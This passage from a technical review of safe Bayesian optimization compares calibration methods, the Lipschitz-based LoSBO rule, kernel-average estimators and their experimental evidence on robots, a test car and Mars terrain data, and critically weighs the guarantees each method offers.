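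The method replays each past run. After every measurement, it fits the Gaussian process to the data so far and checks the intervals against the rest of that run, at 20 confidence levels between 80% and 100%. A kernel passes only if its intervals contain at least the stated share of points at every level, for every past run and every starting point. Among the kernels that pass, SaMBO picks the one with the smallest average σ. A larger kernel variance or a shorter length scale widens the intervals, so each test rules out many other kernels. For a simulated precision robot, about 20 tests were enough to find a nearly optimal kernel.

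SaMBO then trains neural networks for the prior mean and kernel on the past runs, and pulls them towards the chosen kernel where past data are scarce. This step comes from *Meta-Learning Reliable Priors in the Function Space*, where Rothfuss, Heyn and colleagues (2021) found that earlier methods for learning priors were often grossly overconfident.

In simulations with two families of test functions and the robot, SaMBO found good settings much faster than SafeOpt and had no safety violations. For the robot, every kernel that passed the calibration check led to a safe run. But the evidence covers few tasks. Rothfuss and colleagues tested at least four new tasks per setting, and four tasks without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 53% across tasks. They also had far more training data than the drone experiment, with 4,000 to 8,000 past measurements per setting compared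 with 30 flights.

SaMBO has no safety theorem. It assumes that the new machine is drawn from the same distribution as the earlier ones, and Rothfuss and colleagues warn that the method may be unsafe if there is little past data or the new task differs systematically from past ones. The past runs also contained only safe measurements, so the replay never tested the intervals at the unsafe inputs that the new run must avoid.

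*Global Safe Sequential Learning via Efficient Knowledge Transfer* (2024) models the old and new tasks jointly instead of learning a prior first. The old data can then reveal safe regions that have no safe path to the seed, which methods using only the new task's data cannot discover. A wrong estimate of how closely the tasks are related would therefore send the algorithm far from anything it has tested on the new task.

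### Which guarantee suits which application

| Method | Data it needs | Guarantee | Main assumption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Log-determinant bound | The run itself | No unsafe trial in the run, with probability 1 − δ | The norm is at most B |
| SAFE-BOCP | The outcome of every trial | Fewer than Tα unsafe trials | The seed stays safe |
| Held-out rescaling | Validation points | About 95% of similar points lie inside the intervals | New inputs resemble the validation points |
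| Sampled functions | A source of random functions | Each trial is safe with a chosen probability | f resembles the samples |
| SaMBO | Past runs on similar machines | None | The new machine resembles the old ones |

The same percentage means something different in each kind of guarantee. For a run of 20 trials, a failure probability δ of 10% allows one run in ten to contain an unsafe trial. A SAFE-BOCP target of 10% allows one unsafe trial in every run. Per-step safety of 90% allows two unsafe trials per run on average. If the trials were independent, up to 88% of runs could then contain at least one.

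A cap on the rate of unsafe trials suits applications where failures are minor and similar in severity, such as an unwelcome film recommendation or a spoiled batch in a laboratory. It counts a reading just below the threshold the same as a crash. Per-step safety suits a robot that someone can pick up and restart, provided the user plans for the accumulated risk. Applications involving drones, particle accelerators or patients need a guarantee for the whole run. Avery and colleagues, who use a clinical trial as their main example, write that controlling the violation rate alone "is not sufficient for most high-risk applications".

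A first run on fragile hardware is the hardest case for all of these calibration methods. SAFE-BOCP raises the multiplier only after a trial counts as unsafe, and that trial may be the crash the engineer wanted to avoid. Validation points collected safely lie close to the seed, and a new type of machine has no earlier runs to learn from. Calibrating on a simulator or a sturdier prototype avoids the crash, but the result is only as reliable as that system is similar to the real hardware.

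## Deciding safety without the multiplier

In SafeOpt, β affects safety because the lower bound μ − βσ determines which inputs enter the safe set. If an algorithm determines the safe set without β, then β only influences which safe input it tries next, and fixing β at 2 does not affect safety. Fiedler and colleagues proposed such an algorithm in 2024, called Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization (LoSBO).

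### The LoSBO rule

The user supplies the Lipschitz constant L and a hard limit E on the size of the measurement noise. After a reading y at an input x, LoSBO adds to the safe set every input within the distance

(y − E − h) / L

of x. If y is below h + E, it adds nothing. The proof takes two lines.

1. The noise never exceeds E, so f(x) ≥ y − E.
2. At distance d from x, f is therefore at least y − E − L·d, which is at least h whenever d ≤ (y − E − h)/L.

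For example, a reading of 1 at x with h = 0, E = 0.1 and L = 3 certifies every point within (1 − 0.1)/3 = 0.3 of x as safe.

The Gaussian process still picks the next query from the safe set, but neither β nor the kernel appears in the proof. The user can therefore change β or refit the kernel during a run. The guarantee also has no failure probability δ, because it holds in every run in which L and E are correct.

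The original SafeOpt algorithm already needs a Lipschitz constant L, so switching to LoSBO replaces its norm bound with a noise limit. For users of the SafeOpt variant without a Lipschitz constant, L is a new assumption.

Repeated measurements still help, because each reading y gives a valid lower bound, y − E, and the highest bound can be used. If the noise is spread evenly between −0.1 and 0.1, the highest of nine readings is on average 0.08 above the true value, so with E = 0.1 the highest bound is only 0.02 below it.

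Normally distributed noise has no hard limit, but the user can choose E for a planned number of trials. The rule fails only if a reading is too high by more than E. With 20 readings, setting E to 3.3 noise standard deviations keeps the probability of any such reading below 1%.

### Why E is doubled in the experiments

When E equals the true noise limit, a safe input can still produce a reading below the threshold h. If f(x) is 0.02 above h and the noise is −0.1, the reading is 0.08 below h. An operator who sees that reading may trigger an emergency stop even though the input is safe.

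Fiedler and colleagues set E to twice the noise limit in their experiments, so every newly certified input has a true value at least one noise limit above h, and its readings cannot fall below h. This also meets Kim and colleagues' stricter definition of safety, which requires the reading itself to stay above h, provided that the seed's readings do so too. In the example, E = 0.2 reduces the radius from 0.3 to 0.27.

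### Results in simulation

Fiedler and colleagues ran LoSBO with β = 2 on the functions they had used to test SafeOpt, with the same number of runs.

| Algorithm | Runs that never left the seed | Runs with a violation | Final performance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, valid multiplier, correct norm | 30.4% | 0 | 82.5% |
| LoSBO, β = 2 for exploration only | 0.018% | 0 | 90.9% |

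The first and third rows use the same β, so the difference between them comes from the safety rule. The experiment's settings explain much of this difference. The noise never exceeded 0.01, so LoSBO subtracted 0.02 from each reading. SafeOpt used λ = 0.01, which corresponds to a noise standard deviation of 0.1. After one reading at the seed, SafeOpt's interval there had a half-width of 0.20 with β = 2 and about 1.03 with the valid multiplier, so LoSBO started from a much higher lower bound. A smaller λ would have reduced SafeOpt's disadvantage.

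Fiedler and colleagues also suggest that β = 2 is too optimistic for functions of norm 10, and that this speeds up the search. It does not make LoSBO less safe. When they gave LoSBO and SafeOpt a length scale four times too long, LoSBO's performance suffered less than that of SafeOpt with a multiplier computed from the data.

The absence of violations follows from the proof, so it says little about how LoSBO would behave on a real machine. The test conditions were favourable:

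- L came from the test function itself, with a 10% margin, whereas a real user does not know the function.
- The noise was uniform, and its limit was known exactly.
- Each function had a single input, and the seed's true value was at least E above the threshold.

The tests with wrong settings changed the kernel but never L or E, the only two numbers on which LoSBO's safety depends.

### More than a few parameters

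SafeOpt and LoSBO compare inputs on a grid, and a grid with 100 steps for each of six parameters has a trillion points. Fiedler and colleagues avoid the grid with a second algorithm, LoS-GP-UCB, which has the same safety proof as LoSBO. The safe set under the LoSBO rule is a collection of balls, one around each queried input. Within each ball, LoS-GP-UCB runs a gradient search from several starting points to maximize μ + βσ, and it then queries the best input it finds.

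On one-dimensional functions, LoS-GP-UCB performed slightly worse than LoSBO but better than SafeOpt with a valid multiplier. Fiedler and colleagues also ran it on standard test functions with two, six and ten inputs, but compared it there only with random search, so these tests do not show how it ranks among safe methods.

With several parameters, a single L can leave much of the safe region unused. If f changes by up to 3 per unit of one parameter but only 0.3 per unit of another, L has to be about 3, and the algorithm's steps along the second parameter are ten times shorter than necessary. The proof holds for any measure of distance, so a user who knows the sensitivity to each parameter can rescale the parameters first.

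Neither algorithm has a proof that it finds the best safely reachable input. The SafeOpt proof relies on the Gaussian process also determining the safe set. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that LoSBO explores badly in some pathological cases, although they saw none. LoSBO can waste queries. Suppose the noise limit is 0.1, E is 0.2, and an input's true value is 0.05 above h. No reading there can exceed h + 0.15, so the rule never certifies a new input from it. But the Gaussian process keeps marking the input as an expander if a grid neighbour outside the safe set lies within 0.05/L. The user can raise or lower β when the search gets stuck, which SafeOpt does not allow.

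### A test on a car

*Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (Menn, Pelizzari and colleagues, 2025) extended LoSBO to several safety functions, each with its own L and E. The researchers tuned the steering controller of a self-driving test car. The car had to stay within 2 m of its planned path and keep its turning rate below 0.2 rad/s after a simulated sideways disturbance. Tuning one parameter over 15 iterations improved performance by 70%. Tuning three parameters over another 13 iterations improved on the new starting point by about 28%. Neither run violated a limit.

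They estimated L in simulation from a grid of points and their knowledge of the controller. With parameters scaled to run from 0 to 1, they used L = 3 for the turning rate. On the car they used 1.5, based on expert knowledge and what they learned from the simulations. If the car runs used the noise limit of 0.1 listed for the simulations, L = 1.5 meant that a reading could certify inputs at most (0.2 − 0.1)/1.5 = 0.067 away. With L = 3 the distance would have been 0.033, and 15 steps could have covered at most half of the range.

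The car also sent some false readings because of a communication protocol fault. Menn and colleagues take the outcome as a sign of robustness, but the error in a false reading can exceed any noise limit. With L = 4, a reading that is 0.4 too high makes LoSBO certify inputs up to 0.1 too far away, and LoSBO never removes them from the safe set.

In 100 simulated runs per setting, neither their algorithm nor SafeOpt with several safety functions violated a limit, so the simulations don't show which is safer. The clearest advantage of the Lipschitz rule was that they could refit the kernel during the run. They attribute safety violations in two earlier SafeOpt studies to such refitting. Refitting did not always help the search, as it made the results more variable and, in the standard setting, worse.

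### Averaging nearby readings

LoSBO bases each safety certificate on a single reading, but averaging many readings reduces the effect of noise. *A computationally lightweight safe learning algorithm* (2023) replaced SafeOpt's Gaussian process with the Nadaraya–Watson estimator, a kernel average that predicts the value at an input as a weighted average of the readings within distance w of that input.

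Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, adapted this method to agents that move from state to state, as in SafeMDP. Suppose n readings lie within distance w of a state and count equally. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true value differs from their average by less than

Lw + (R/n) √(1 + n) √(2 ln(2|S| √(1 + n) / δ))

for all |S| states, at all steps, and for both the reward and the safety function. The first term covers the difference between the state and its neighbours, and the second covers the noise, with R limiting its tails as in the log-determinant bound. (With unequal weights, the sum of the weights replaces n in R/n, and the sum of their squares replaces n under the roots.) The algorithm then extends the safe set from the lower bound with L, as SafeOpt does.

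More readings shrink the second term but not the first, so the interval is never narrower than ±Lw. A smaller w lowers this limit but leaves fewer readings to average. The table compares the two methods in the example with h = 0 and L = 3, assuming that all readings equal 1. The kernel average uses R = 0.1, w = 0.03, 1,000 inputs and δ = 0.01.

| Rule | Certified distance |
| --- | --- |
| LoSBO, noise never exceeds 0.1 | 0.30 |
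| LoSBO, normal noise with standard deviation 0.1, 20 trials, 99% confidence | 0.22 |
| Kernel average, 1 reading | 0.07 |
| Kernel average, 20 readings within distance w | 0.26 |

For a tuning run of a few dozen trials, the simpler rule therefore lets exploration reach further. The kernel average suits agents that collect thousands of readings, partly because it needs little computation. On a finite map, each new reading changes only a few running totals at nearby states, so the computation per update stays the same as data accumulates, whereas it grows for an exact Gaussian process.

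Murali and colleagues compared their algorithm with an existing Gaussian process method on terrain data from Mars, where slopes steeper than 29° counted as unsafe.

| | Kernel average | Gaussian process, β = 4.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety violations | 0 | 1 |
| Time for the exploration phase | 0.79 s | 10.73 s |
| Time for the later phase | 35.0 s | 75.9 s |
| States reported as certified safe | 1,979 | 674 |

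The difference in computing time is large and credible, but the other rows are weaker evidence. The map has 40 × 40 = 1,600 cells, a sixth of them unsafe, so 1,979 cannot be the number of distinct safe cells. The baseline was also designed to stop expanding its safe set early, once its best policy led back into the safe region. Its single violation occurred with a constant β, so it is not evidence about Gaussian processes with a valid multiplier.

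The safety guarantee of the kernel average also depends on L, which Murali and colleagues set to 0.08 per cell for both an artificial map and the Mars terrain. On Mars, this assumes that the ground never goes from flat to steeper than 4.6° between neighbouring cells. They do not report checking this assumption against the terrain. If it holds, the method is cautious. With five readings near a cell, the average slope there must be below about 17° before the algorithm certifies the next cell.

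In *Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost*, Baumann, Kowalczyk and colleagues (2025) found the same tradeoff on a simulated robot arm with two tuning parameters. After about 400 trials, SafeOpt took around an hour to choose the next one, while the kernel average took 12.3 seconds. The kernel average expanded its safe set faster at first but stopped after about 60 trials, and SafeOpt eventually certified a larger set. On the real arm, the kernel average had no failures and improved the controller faster than SafeOpt.

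### Choosing L instead of β

Baumann and colleagues argue that a limit on the slope, L, is more intuitive than a norm bound, and this is its main advantage. An engineer can say how much the tracking error might change if a gain increases by 0.1 and check the answer in a simulator, but nobody can do the same for an RKHS norm or a bare multiplier. Fiedler and colleagues suggest deriving L from physical knowledge or detailed simulations, and leave practitioners to judge case by case whether the result is reliable. Stenger and colleagues recommend a sensitivity analysis or a simulation, but warn that finding an upper limit is not trivial in practice.

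A wrong L is as dangerous as a wrong β. In the table, the true value at x is at least 0.9, as in the example above, and the true steepest slope of f is 3.

| L entered by the user | Certified distance | Lowest possible true value at that distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 | 0.60 | −0.90 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| 12 | 0.075 | 0.68 |

Setting L too high slows the search. Suppose f falls from 1 at the seed with a constant slope of 0.5, and the readings happen to be exact. With E = 0.1 and L = 3, LoSBO needs 13 steps to reach the point where f is 0.2. With L = 6, it needs 26 steps, more than the 20 queries in the simulations. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) lists the caution caused by Lipschitz bounds as one of the practical bottlenecks in expanding a safe region.

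L also has to be at least as large as the function's steepest slope, which for a controller often occurs at the edge of instability. Safe measurements come from the stable side of that edge, so an estimate of L based on them tends to be too low. If performance drops discontinuously at some gain, no finite L is valid, and the engineer has to find a safety measure that worsens gradually.

Under a squared exponential kernel with k(x, x) = 1 and length scale l, a norm bound of B implies a slope limit L of B/l. For a norm of 10 the limit is 10/l, which certifies inputs no further from a seed with an exactly known value of 1 than a multiplier of 10 does. LoSBO therefore takes longer steps away from such a seed only if the user knows a tighter slope limit than the norm implies.

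A cautious user can require an input to pass the LoSBO rule and also satisfy μ − βσ ≥ h. With a valid β, the input is safe if L and E are correct, and safe with probability 1 − δ if only the norm bound is correct. Requiring both tests shrinks the safe set, and a valid β will often stop the search. A fixed β of 3 is less restrictive, and it cannot weaken the LoSBO guarantee because every input must still pass the LoSBO rule.
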